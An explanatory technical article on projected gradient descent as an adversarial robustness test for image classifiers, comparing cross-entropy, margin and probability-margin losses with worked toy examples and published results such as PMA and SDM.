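# Projected gradient descent as an adversarial test: how the choice of loss changes the errors it finds

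## What does a projected gradient descent test measure?

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an optimisation method that researchers use to test how easily a small change to an input makes a classifier wrong. The tester starts with an image that the classifier gets right and repeatedly changes its pixels slightly in the direction that most increases a chosen loss, which is a measure of the classifier's error. If a step takes the image further than a fixed distance from the original, the tester moves it back within that limit. If the predicted class becomes wrong at any step, the altered image is an adversarial example. The model's measured robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly throughout.

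Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe PGD and its variants in *SDM* as close to a universal benchmark for robustness. The name "projected gradient descent" is slightly inaccurate because the attack climbs a function. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) note this in a footnote in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* but keep the acronym.

### The classifier and the allowed changes

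A classifier with K classes turns an input x into K raw scores, the logits z_1 to z_K, and predicts the class with the highest one. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the most probable class is also the class with the highest logit.

A toy classifier small enough to work by hand will be useful throughout. Its images have two pixels, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and it has three classes with these logits:

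- cat: 4a
- dog: 2b − 0.3
- truck: a + b − 1

The image a = 0.50, b = 0.95 has the true label cat. Its logits are 2.00, 1.60 and 0.45, which give probabilities of 0.53, 0.36 and 0.11, so the model correctly predicts cat.

The definition of a "small change" is part of the threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The capabilities are expressed as a set S(x) of allowed inputs around x, and the size of this set is the perturbation budget ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm, each pixel may change by at most ε, and all of them may change at once. Under the ℓ2 norm, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others. In both cases the tester also excludes inputs with values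 outside the valid pixel range, since no image has a pixel brighter than white. For the toy image with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, a may range from 0.40 to 0.60, and b from 0.85 to 1.00, because the pixel range excludes the values up to 1.05 that the norm alone would allow.

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs with 3,072 pixel values each, and the most common ℓ∞ budget for it is 8/255, or about 0.031. The budget has to be small enough that the true label stays the same everywhere in S(x). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey, which no classifier can be expected to label correctly.

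Real attackers need not stay within a norm ball, and Carlini and colleagues call the ℓp threat model highly limited. They defend it by arguing that a model that fails inside such a small, well-defined set will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too, although success inside the set does not ensure success outside it.

### Worst-case error, and why a failed search proves nothing

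Call the 0-1 error 1 when the prediction is wrong and 0 when it is right. Robustness at one input depends on the largest 0-1 error anywhere in S(x), and averaging that over the data gives the adversarial risk:

adversarial risk = E over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in S(x) of 1{predicted class at x′ ≠ y} ]

Here y is the true label, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. True robust accuracy is one minus this risk. Since x belongs to S(x), an input that the classifier gets wrong unperturbed counts as an error, so robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy.

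The inner maximum is hard to compute. A tester can estimate average-case error by averaging over a few hundred random inputs, but random sampling is nearly useless for finding the worst case. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Checking every point of S(x) would find the maximum in theory, but it is infeasible in practice.

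A projected gradient descent test searches S(x) for a point that the classifier gets wrong. Finding one proves that the classifier is not robust at x, and anyone can check the result by running the classifier on that point. If the search finds nothing, such a point may still exist. Measured robust accuracy counts x as robust in that case, so it is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for the inputs tested.

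The test's upper bound on robust accuracy is exact when it is 0%, because the true value cannot be lower. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) lists one such case, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% robust accuracy. When the test gives 60%, the true value could be lower.

An attack can greatly underestimate adversarial risk. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) define "obscurity" as the true adversarial risk minus the risk that a particular attack measures. They retested PixelDefend, a defence for image classifiers, on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 75% under the original style of evaluation and below 10% under theirs, so at least 65 points of the first figure came from the weakness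 of the attack. They also note that this error differs from the ordinary error of testing on a limited sample of images, which can raise or lower measured accuracy and shrinks as more images are added. Missed adversarial examples always raise measured accuracy, and a larger test set doesn't correct for them.

The other approach is to prove that S(x) contains no errors, which gives a lower bound on robustness. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) judged proofs to be sound but substantially harder to carry out. Attacks remain the usual test.

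### What the search climbs

A gradient method cannot maximize the 0-1 error directly, because the error's gradient is zero wherever it exists and so gives no direction to move in. If the toy image moves slightly away from (0.50, 0.95), the prediction is still cat and the error stays at 0. At the boundary between cat and dog, the error jumps to 1 and the gradient does not exist.

The tester therefore climbs a surrogate loss, a function that does have a useful slope and that should be high where errors are. Two surrogates dominate the literature:

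cross-entropy loss = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_i exp(z_i)

margin loss = −z_y + max over i ≠ y of z_i

At the toy image the cross-entropy is 0.63 and the margin loss is −0.40 (dog's 1.60 minus cat's 2.00).

Cross-entropy and the margin loss are closely related because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a smooth approximation of a maximum. Cross-entropy equals log(1 + Σ exp(z_i − z_y)), where the sum runs over the wrong classes only. With two classes, the sum has one term, and cross-entropy rises exactly when the margin loss does. With three or more, every wrong class contributes, so cross-entropy can rise without the margin loss rising, and a high cross-entropy no longer guarantees an error. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) makes this last point, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats it.

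The margin loss has a clearer meaning because it is positive exactly when some wrong class scores higher than the true one. Robey and colleagues prove that if the highest margin loss over the allowed set S(x) is positive, the point that attains it is an adversarial example, and if it is zero or negative, S(x) contains none. This result applies to the true maximum, but a gradient search on a deep network can get stuck at a lower local maximum, and then a negative margin loss does not rule out an adversarial example. Gowal and colleagues found that the two losses perform about equally well on most models, though the margin loss does slightly better on some.

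### From one step to many

The ancestor of PGD takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, treated the loss as if it were linear near x. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, a change δ raises the loss by roughly Σ g_i δ_i. When no δ_i may exceed ε in size, that sum is largest if every pixel spends its full budget in the direction of its own gradient entry:

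x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

The fast gradient sign method moves each pixel by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. Under a linear approximation, this raises the score by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. An image has thousands of entries, so changes too small to see in any one pixel can add up to a large change in the score. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its contributions cancel on average. For logistic regression, the linear approximation is exact, so the method finds the worst point in the ℓ∞ ball. Goodfellow and colleagues used it with ε = 0.25 on a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

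A deep network's loss is curved, so the best direction at x may be a poor one further away. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) replaced the single large step with many small sign steps, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping the image back into the allowed range. They moved each pixel by 1 level out of 255 per step and took ten steps for a budget of 8. They noted that none of their methods guarantees a misclassification. Mądry and colleagues later identified the iterated method as essentially projected gradient descent, a standard tool of constrained optimisation, and ran it from random starting points.

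The full procedure, close to the pseudocode that Gowal and colleagues give, runs as follows for an ℓ∞ budget:

1. Draw a random starting point in S(x).
2. Compute the gradient of the surrogate loss with respect to the pixels. Training uses the same machinery to adjust the network's weights; here the weights stay fixed and the image moves.
3. Add α · sign(gradient) to the image, where α is the step size. Under an ℓ2 budget the tester typically divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs.
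4. Project: replace the result with the nearest point in S(x). For ℓ∞ this means clipping every pixel to the range from max(0, x_i − ε) to min(1, x_i + ε). An ℓ2 ball calls for shrinking the whole change until its length is ε.
5. Run the classifier on the new point. If the prediction is wrong, keep the point and stop.
6. Otherwise go back to line 2, up to a fixed number of steps.
7. If the steps run out, restart from line 1 with a fresh random point, up to a fixed number of restarts.

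The surrogate loss guides the search, but the 0-1 error determines whether it has succeeded. In line 5, the tester checks the 0-1 error at every step because a later step could change the image so that the model classifies it correctly again.

Restarts matter because the loss surface has many peaks, and which one a run reaches depends on where it begins. Mądry and colleagues measured one adversarially trained network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at ε = 0.3 with several versions of the test:

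| Attack | Steps | Runs per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| Fast gradient sign | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

All rows in the table are for the same network and differ only in the effort spent on the search. The first attack overstates the network's robust accuracy by at least 6.3 points.

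Mądry and colleagues nonetheless conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better maxima than PGD, which they called a "universal" first-order adversary. They had run PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of images, and the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence that PGD increases the loss consistently, but the loss was cross-entropy, a surrogate for classification error, so the experiments don't show how many errors PGD misses when it uses that loss. Mądry and colleagues had released their networks as a public challenge, and Gowal and colleagues later reduced the MNIST network's accuracy under attack to 88.21% with better-tuned PGD. With a different surrogate, they reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 44.03%, compared with 45.8% in the original paper. These are modest drops, on networks that have held up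 unusually well.

### Two steps by hand

Back to the toy image at (0.50, 0.95), with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, a step size of 0.06 and cross-entropy as the surrogate. To keep the arithmetic clean, the search starts at the image itself instead of a random point. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out the gradient of cross-entropy as

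(p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + Σ over i ≠ y of p_i · ∇z_i

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss pushes the true class's logit down and each wrong class's logit up in proportion to that wrong class's probability. The gradients of the toy logits with respect to (a, b) are (4, 0) for cat, (0, 2) for dog and (1, 1) for truck.

In the first step, the probabilities are 0.531, 0.356 and 0.113, so the gradient is −0.469 · (4, 0) + 0.356 · (0, 2) + 0.113 · (1, 1), or about (−1.76, 0.82). Its signs are (−1, +1), so a falls by 0.06 to 0.44 and b rises by 0.06 to 1.01. The new value of a is within its range of 0.40 to 0.60, but b is above the maximum pixel value, so projection sets it to 1.00.

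The second step starts at (0.44, 1.00), where the gradient is about (−2.07, 0.97), with the same signs as before. The step leads to (0.38, 1.06), and projection now changes both coordinates. It raises a to 0.40, the lowest value the budget allows, and lowers b to 1.00, the top of the pixel range.

| Point after projection | Cat | Dog | Truck | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
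| (0.50, 0.95) | 2.00 | 1.60 | 0.45 | 0.63 | −0.40 | cat |
| (0.44, 1.00) | 1.76 | 1.70 | 0.44 | 0.79 | −0.06 | cat |
| (0.40, 1.00) | 1.60 | 1.70 | 0.40 | 0.88 | +0.10 | dog |

The search has found an adversarial example. (One fast gradient sign step of size 0.1, clipped to the pixel range, would have landed on the same corner, because the signs of the gradient never change here. Small steps pay off when they do.)

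Because the toy model is linear, its true robustness is also easy to work out. Dog's lead over cat is 2b − 0.3 − 4a, which is greatest where a is as low and b as high as the budget allows. With b at 1.00, dog beats cat once a drops below 0.425, and truck never comes close to winning, so an error exists only for budgets above 0.075. At a budget of 0.07, the search would find no error and the image really would be robust, but the tester would see the same output if the search had missed an error. This kind of check is infeasible for a deep network on CIFAR-10, because the ℓ∞ ball has up to 2^3072 corners and the worst point need not be at one of them.

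The step size of 0.06 was chosen to keep the numbers simple. In real tests, the results can depend heavily on the step size, so Croce and Hein built Auto-PGD, a variant that adjusts it automatically.

### Which error, and with what access

The run above was untargeted, so any wrong class counted as a success. A targeted run picks one wrong class t and tries to make the model predict it, for instance by increasing log p_t or the difference z_t − z_y. Kurakin and colleagues introduced a version that targets the class the model finds least likely, because ImageNet, a large photograph collection, has many near-identical classes, and an untargeted attack might only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another. Sometimes the application determines the target, as in Carlini and colleagues' example of malware detection, where the defender may care only about malicious programs that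 are classified as benign.

The goal also affects what counts as success. Suppose a tester sets truck as the target of the toy search. The search then maximizes truck's logit minus cat's, b − 3a − 1, which has gradient (−3, 1), and moves to the same corner, (0.40, 1.00). Truck's logit there is 0.40 and cat's is 1.60, so the run fails to reach its target. But the prediction at that corner is still dog, so a tester measuring robust accuracy should count it as an error.

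PGD also requires an adversary with full access to the network and its weights, because it uses gradients. This is called a white-box setting. Carlini and colleagues defend this deliberately harsh condition with Kerckhoffs' principle, the old rule in cryptography that designers should assume the attacker knows how the system works. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands attackers who know less, but a model that withstands those attackers may still fail against a white-box attack.

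Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network kept 95.7% accuracy against adversarial examples that PGD had made on an independently trained copy, compared with 89.3% when PGD attacked the network directly. The first kind of attack, called a transfer attack, can badly overstate a model's robustness. Uesato and colleagues describe a model that lost almost no accuracy to a transfer attack even though its true accuracy under attack was 0%.

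Testers with full access to a network sometimes choose not to use its gradients. The gradients can be tiny or noisy even though the network still makes the same errors. This is called gradient masking, and it can make PGD's steps erratic or too small to matter. Uesato and colleagues avoided the problem with SPSA, an older optimisation method that needs only the model's outputs. SPSA draws a random pattern of +1s and −1s across the pixels, evaluates the loss a small distance along the pattern and the same distance in the opposite direction, and uses the difference to estimate the slope. Averaging over many patterns gives an approximate gradient, which the attack uses to take a step and project as in PGD. With gradient-free attacks like this, they reduced the accuracy of several published defences to close to zero.

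AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein published in 2020, includes a gradient-free search for the same reason. Three of the attacks are white-box. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs and can make up to 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

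## Why can cross-entropy rise while the prediction stays correct?

Cross-entropy depends only on p_y, the probability that the model gives to the true class, and rises as p_y falls. The prediction stays correct as long as p_y is larger than the probability of every other class. An attack can therefore lower p_y a long way without changing the prediction if the lost probability is spread over many wrong classes.

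### How much a loss value reveals

Suppose a classifier with K classes predicts correctly. The true class then has the largest of K probabilities that add up to 1, so p_y is at least 1/K and the cross-entropy, −log p_y, is at most log K. Now suppose the prediction is wrong. Some wrong class has a probability at least as large as p_y, and the two can't add up to more than 1. So p_y is at most 1/2, and the cross-entropy is at least log 2, or about 0.693. This leaves three cases:

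- below log 2, the prediction is certainly correct
- above log K, it is certainly wrong
- between log 2 and log K, it can be either

With two classes the middle range is empty, because log K equals log 2. The range runs from 0.693 to 2.303 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and up to 6.908 for the thousand classes of ImageNet. The toy classifier has three classes, so its range ends at 1.099. The last two points of the search worked by hand both fall within that range. The prediction was still cat at a loss of 0.79, and it was dog at 0.88.

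*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* gives an example that, with ten classes, compares two perturbed images roughly like these. The first gives the true class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The prediction is correct, but the loss is 2.21, close to the highest possible for a correct prediction. The second gives the true class 0.49 and a single wrong class 0.51, which is an error with a loss of only 0.71, close to the lowest possible for an error. A search that keeps the image with the higher cross-entropy will therefore keep the one that the model classifies correctly. With more classes, the first loss can grow without limit, while the second stays near log 2.

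Cross-entropy is still a suitable loss for training because, divided by log 2, it is an upper bound on the 0-1 error. Training lowers this bound, and a low enough bound rules out errors. An attacker raises the same bound, but this doesn't force the error to rise. Robey and colleagues conclude that the attacker and the defender should optimise different functions, whereas standard adversarial training uses cross-entropy for both.

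Comparing models by their average loss under attack can also rank them wrongly. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) study a general setting that includes the usual per-image budget as a special case. They find that a loss always ranks classifiers in the same order as their worst-case error only if it takes one constant value on all correct outputs for a given label and a higher constant value on all errors. Cross-entropy and the margin loss fail this condition because both fall as a correct prediction becomes more confident. They also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks whose order reverses when cross-entropy replaces the classification error. So although the margin loss reliably indicates an error at one point, its average over a test set is not a robustness score, and a tester still has to count errors.

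### Failed attacks with a high loss

Real networks do produce outputs in the ambiguous range. In their paper on Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), an attack described later, Liu and colleagues report the outputs for two perturbed versions of one image whose true label is class 4. Both perturbations are within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| | Class 4 (true) | Class 6 | Other eight classes | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | Prediction |
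|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attack | 30.25% | 20.24% | 49.5% | 1.196 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Successful attack | 34.74% | 57.45% | 7.8% | 1.057 | +0.50 | 6 |

The failed attack took more probability away from the true class than the successful one did. But half of that probability went to eight classes that were far from becoming the prediction, and class 6 was left ten percentage points below the true class.

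Liu and colleagues measured how common this is by adversarially training six CIFAR-10 networks of different designs. They attacked each network with PGD and with three other published methods: Carlini and Wagner's attack, FAB and Jitter. For images on which PGD failed and another attack succeeded, they compared the cross-entropy of PGD's failed image with that of the successful one. On a ResNet-18, for example, Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on 190 images that PGD had missed, and PGD's failed images had a cross-entropy 0.105 higher on average. FAB succeeded on 213 images that PGD had missed, and the average difference was 0.201. Across all their settings, they put the rate of such cases at 1.5% to 3%.

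If PGD had got stuck on a low peak, the images on which it failed would have had a lower loss than those on which it succeeded. On average their loss was higher, so PGD had raised the loss as intended, but doing so had led to images that the model still classified correctly. The count of these failures is only approximate. It includes every image that PGD missed and the other attack caught, but the higher loss is an average over that group, so some of the images may be ordinary search failures. The count also leaves out errors that both attacks missed.

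PGD and Carlini and Wagner's method each miss some images that the other catches. On a ResNet-34, with 500 steps for each attack, Carlini and Wagner's method caught 1.57% of the whole dataset that PGD missed, and PGD caught 1.84% that Carlini and Wagner's method missed. The two attacks differ in more than their loss, but the result suggests that we should not assume one kind of objective finds everything the other does.

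### Where the two gradients point

The gradient of cross-entropy from the hand-worked search can be regrouped. The true class's logit goes down with weight 1 − p_y, which equals the sum of all the wrong-class probabilities, so each wrong class can be paired with its own share of that push:

gradient of cross-entropy = Σ over i ≠ y of p_i · (∇z_i − ∇z_y)

gradient of margin loss = ∇z_r − ∇z_y, where r is the wrong class with the highest logit

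Each bracket is the direction that most quickly closes the gap between one wrong class and the true class. Cross-entropy adds up these directions for all the wrong classes, weighting each by that class's probability. The margin loss uses only the direction towards the runner-up, r.

In the failed attack in the table, class 6 has 20.24 of the 69.75 percentage points of probability assigned to wrong classes, so it gets 29% of the weight in the cross-entropy gradient. The other 71% goes to eight classes that are further behind. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the step uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it depends on how the classes are weighted but not on the gradient's length. If the combined contribution of the eight weaker classes outweighs an opposing contribution from class 6 at some pixel, that pixel takes a full step in the wrong direction for reaching class 6.

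This did not arise in the toy classifier. The direction towards dog is (−4, 2) and the direction towards truck is (−3, 1). They have the same signs, so any weighting of the two gives the same step.

### An exact maximum that is not an error

Robey and colleagues work through a case in which the directions do conflict. The example illustrates the thesis's argument about weak attackers and is small enough to check by hand. The input has two coordinates, x_1 and x_2, which need not lie between 0 and 1, and the three logits are:

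- class 1: −x_2
- class 2: −x_1
- class 3: x_1

The starting point is (0, −1), its true class is 1, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.8. The logits at the start are 1, 0 and 0.

The direction towards class 2 is (−1, 1) and the direction towards class 3 is (1, 1). Both wrong classes have the same probability, so the sideways parts cancel in the cross-entropy gradient, leaving only the upward part. The search moves straight up to the limit of the perturbation budget at (0, −0.2), where the logits are 0.2, 0 and 0 and the prediction is still class 1.

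This point is the true maximum of cross-entropy within the budget. If the attacker shifts x_1 by h, the largest upward move that the budget still allows is √(0.64 − h²), and maximising the loss then means maximising

(e^h + e^−h) · e^√(0.64 − h²)

Robey and colleagues concluded from a plot that this expression is largest at h = 0. This can be proved with calculus, because the expression is symmetric about h = 0 and its logarithm has slope tanh h − h/√(0.64 − h²), which is negative for every positive h in range.

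The attacker increases the margin loss by picking one of the two wrong classes, say class 3, and moving the full allowed distance along (1, 1). The attack ends at about (0.57, −0.43), where the prediction is wrong.

| Point | Logits (classes 1, 2, 3) | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | 1.00, 0, 0 | 0.55 | −1.00 | 1 |
| (0, −0.2) | 0.20, 0, 0 | 0.97 | −0.20 | 1 |
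| (0.57, −0.43) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | +0.13 | 3 |

The same failure occurs at every budget between 1/√2 (about 0.71) and 1, not only at 0.8. An error exists as soon as the budget exceeds 1/√2, but by the same calculation, the point of maximum cross-entropy is correctly classified for every budget below 1. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy perfectly therefore ends on a correct prediction even though an error is within the budget.

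The example is about where the maximum lies, which is slightly different from what a PGD test would report. A run that starts at the original point goes straight up and never reaches an error, but one that starts far enough to one side moves around the edge of the allowed disc towards the top and crosses the region of errors on the way. A tester would find these errors by checking the prediction at every step, but not by checking only the final point.

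### When the margin loss is the worse guide

The margin loss can also send a search in the wrong direction, for a different reason. In another three-class model, the true class is cat and the attacker can change only one pixel, by an amount u between −0.1 and 0.1. The dog logit minus the cat logit is −0.2 + u, and the truck logit minus the cat logit is −0.5 − 6u.

At u = 0 dog is the runner-up, so the margin loss has slope +1 and the search raises u to 0.1. Dog is still 0.1 behind cat, and the search is stuck without finding an error. The cross-entropy gradient also includes truck. The probabilities of dog and truck are 0.34 and 0.25, so the gradient is 0.34 · 1 + 0.25 · (−6), or about −1.16. The search with cross-entropy therefore lowers u to −0.1, where truck leads cat by 0.1, and finds an error. Truck started further behind cat than dog did, but its score relative to cat changes six times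 as fast with u, and the cross-entropy gradient depends on both.

Here the margin loss is highest at the error, as Robey and colleagues' proof requires, but the search failed to reach it. A restart can fix that, because truck is the runner-up whenever u is below about −0.043, so about 29% of random starting points lead to the error. Running a separate search for each wrong class would also fix it. More optimisation doesn't help in the same way in the earlier example, because cross-entropy is highest at a point where the prediction is still correct.

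The margin loss works better once the search is targeting a wrong class it can reach within the perturbation budget and the other classes would only divert it. Cross-entropy works better earlier, when it isn't yet clear which wrong class is within reach.

### The gap between probabilities

One way to get some of both is to measure the gap after softmax instead of before it. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, propose the probability margin loss:

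probability margin loss = p_r − p_y = (exp(z_r) − exp(z_y)) / Σ_i exp(z_i)

Like the margin loss, it is positive exactly when the prediction is wrong. The difference is in the gradient. Write the ordinary cross-entropy as −log p_y and the targeted version, which raises the runner-up, as log p_r. Adding the two gives z_r − z_y, so the margin loss is their plain sum. The gradient of the probability margin loss is a weighted sum of the same two parts:

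p_y · (gradient of −log p_y) + p_r · (gradient of log p_r)

Multiplying this out gives each wrong class i other than the runner-up an upward push of (p_y − p_r) · p_i. The search therefore pushes up several wrong classes while the true class is well ahead. As the runner-up catches up with the true class, p_y − p_r shrinks to zero and the whole upward push goes to the runner-up. For the failed attack in SDM's table, class 6 would receive about 82% of the upward weight, compared with 29% under cross-entropy and 100% under the margin loss.

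Xie and colleagues tested the losses on 29 adversarially trained networks from the top of RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Each search was PGD with 100 steps, at a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet, so only the loss changed. A selection of the robust accuracies, in per cent, where lower means that the attack found more errors:

| Data | Network | Cross-entropy | Margin | Probability margin |
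|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | RWRN-70-16 | 73.98 | 71.94 | 71.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | "Mixing" | 74.96 | 69.52 | 69.49 |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-70-16 | 48.19 | 43.90 | 43.66 |
| ImageNet | Swin-L | 59.47 | 59.31 | 57.97 |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-L | 58.42 | 58.63 | 57.24 |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-T+CS | 51.20 | 49.80 | 48.28 |

On CIFAR-10, the margin loss finds about two points more errors than cross-entropy on six of the ten networks, whereas Gowal and colleagues found the two losses roughly tied in 2019. On ImageNet, the order sometimes reverses, and cross-entropy finds slightly more errors on ConvNeXt-L. The probability margin loss finds more errors than either on all 29 networks, although its lead over the margin loss on CIFAR-10 is usually only about a fifth of a point. On ImageNet, it leads the best of the older losses by an average of 1.22 points. This may be because, among a thousand classes,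 the current runner-up is often not the class the attack can reach within its budget, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

The result doesn't seem to depend on details of the set-up. According to the supplement to *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, multiplying p_r by factors from 0.5 to 1.5 changed the measured accuracy by at most 0.56 points on the six networks tried. Replacing the sign steps with Adam, a common optimiser for training networks, made the attacks weaker, but the probability margin loss still beat cross-entropy and the margin loss on all six. Like cross-entropy, though, the probability margin loss uses softmax, which can make its gradient too small to compute with when one logit is much larger than the rest.

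The full Probability Margin Attack (PMA) adds a schedule, which Xie and colleagues took over from an older method called the Margin Decomposition attack. It works as follows for a run of 100 steps:

1. Start from a random point within the budget.
2. For the first 25 steps, climb only one half of the loss. Odd-numbered runs lower p_y, and even-numbered runs raise p_r.
3. For the remaining 75 steps, climb the whole gap, p_r − p_y.
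4. Within each stage, begin with a step size of twice the budget and shrink it smoothly towards zero.

The main experiments used one run per image, so, going by the written procedure, every run began by lowering p_y. This schedule reduced the accuracy of RWRN-70-16 from 71.76% to 71.10% and of Swin-L from 57.97% to 57.35%.

The older Margin Decomposition attack uses the same stages with the logit margin. On ImageNet, PMA's figures were only 0.04 to 0.55 points lower, a much smaller lead than the probability margin loss had over the margin loss under plain PGD. A good schedule evidently makes up for much of the logit margin's tendency to fix on one class too early. The new loss is still an improvement, and it adds no computation per step. In a timing test on one ImageNet network, PMA took 718 seconds, compared with 22,328 for AutoAttack.

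### Sequential Difference Maximization

SDM, like PMA, tries to make the highest wrong-class probability exceed p_y by as much as possible. Liu and colleagues argue that maximizing this gap directly tends to get the search stuck, because lowering p_y and raising the highest wrong-class probability are only partly the same task. Their attack handles the two tasks in turn. It runs in cycles, each divided into stages of a few ordinary sign-and-project steps. Each stage starts where the last one ended and maximizes a different loss.

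Stage 1 climbs −p_y, which lowers the true class's probability without regard to where it goes. Each later stage, numbered n, climbs what Liu and colleagues call the Directional Probability Difference Ratio (DPDR). Let q_n be the n-th largest of all the class probabilities. As long as the prediction is still correct, the ratio simplifies to

DPDR = (p_r − p_y) / (p_r − q_n + ζ)

where ζ is a tiny constant, 10^−10, that prevents division by zero. The numerator is negative. The search can raise the ratio by closing the gap between the runner-up and the true class, or by pushing the n-th class further below the runner-up, which makes the denominator larger. After the attack succeeds, the numerator turns positive and a larger denominator would lower the ratio, so the full formula contains a sign term that flips the denominator and keeps pushing the n-th class down.

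SDM is close to PMA in stage 2 and adds to it in stages 3 to 5. While the prediction is correct, the true class has the largest probability and the runner-up the second largest, so q_2 equals p_r in stage 2. The denominator is then the constant ζ, and since sign steps ignore the gradient's scale, stage 2 increases the probability gap directly. Stages 3 to 5 use the third, fourth and fifth most probable classes in turn. In the failed attack above, stage 3 would compare class 6, at 20.24%, with class 1, at 9.83%, and the search could raise the ratio by taking probability from class 1. This targets the classes across which cross-entropy had spread the probability.

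On the ResNet-18, SDM succeeded on all but 20 of the 190 images where PGD failed and Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded. On the ResNet-34, SDM succeeded where PGD failed on 2.24% of the whole dataset. SDM's versions of those images had an average cross-entropy of 1.03, compared with 1.19 for PGD's. SDM therefore found more errors at a lower loss, as one would expect if cross-entropy had been misleading the search.

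It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from the extra stages. Liu and colleagues don't include PMA among their baselines. In an earlier version by Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Sequential Difference Maximization*, SDM beat PGD by 3.49 points on average over several defences, but beat Auto-PGD with a loss based on the gap between logits by only 1.57. SDM's lead is therefore less than half as large against an attack that already uses a better loss and an adaptive step size. The advantage also depends on the budget. In Liu and colleagues' 2026 figures for CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD is ahead from 16/255 upwards, with a success rate of 92.93% against SDM's 92.63% at 16/255, although they write that SDM is the strongest attack at every budget they tried.

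Liu and colleagues stress the need for tuning as a limitation of their attack. A tester must decide how to divide the steps among cycles, stages and steps per stage, and a bad division weakens the attack considerably. Liu and colleagues found their settings by trial. They divide 100 steps into two cycles of five stages with ten steps each, and 1,000 steps into five cycles of five stages with 40 steps each. They have no theory that predicts these numbers, and they warn that a new architecture or dataset may need fresh calibration. A tester who reuses the published settings on an unfamiliar model could therefore miss errors because of poor tuning rather than the choice of loss.

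## What goes wrong when the gap between scores is very large?

Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by the same positive number doesn't change which logit is highest, so the classifier's predictions and true robust accuracy stay the same. But the cross-entropy gradient changes, and if the multiplier is large enough, a computer can no longer calculate it correctly. PGD then moves the image in the wrong direction or doesn't move it at all.

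### The toy search in 32-bit arithmetic

At the toy image (0.50, 0.95), the logits for cat, dog and truck are 2.00, 1.60 and 0.45. Multiplying them by 50 gives 100, 80 and 22.5, so cat now leads dog by 20. Softmax then gives probabilities of about 2.1 × 10^−9 for dog, about 2.2 × 10^−34 for truck, and very slightly less than 1 for cat.

Networks commonly run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. This format can represent a number as small as 10^−34, but the largest number below 1 that it can represent is about 0.99999994. Cat's probability is much closer to 1 than that, so it rounds to exactly 1.

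The cross-entropy gradient multiplies the true class's gradient by p_y − 1, which is now 0. The gradients of the three scaled logits are (200, 0), (0, 100) and (50, 50), so the result changes as follows:

exact gradient ≈ (−4.1 × 10^−7, 2.1 × 10^−7)

32-bit gradient ≈ (1.1 × 10^−32, 2.1 × 10^−7)

The search should lower pixel a, because that lowers cat's score. But with cat's term gone, only truck's term is left for pixel a. That term is tiny but positive, so a sign step raises a by the full 0.06. The search moves to (0.56, 1.00), where cat leads by 27, and the next step ends at the corner (0.60, 1.00), where cat leads by 35. The tester would count the image as robust, even though the adversarial example exists at (0.40, 1.00).

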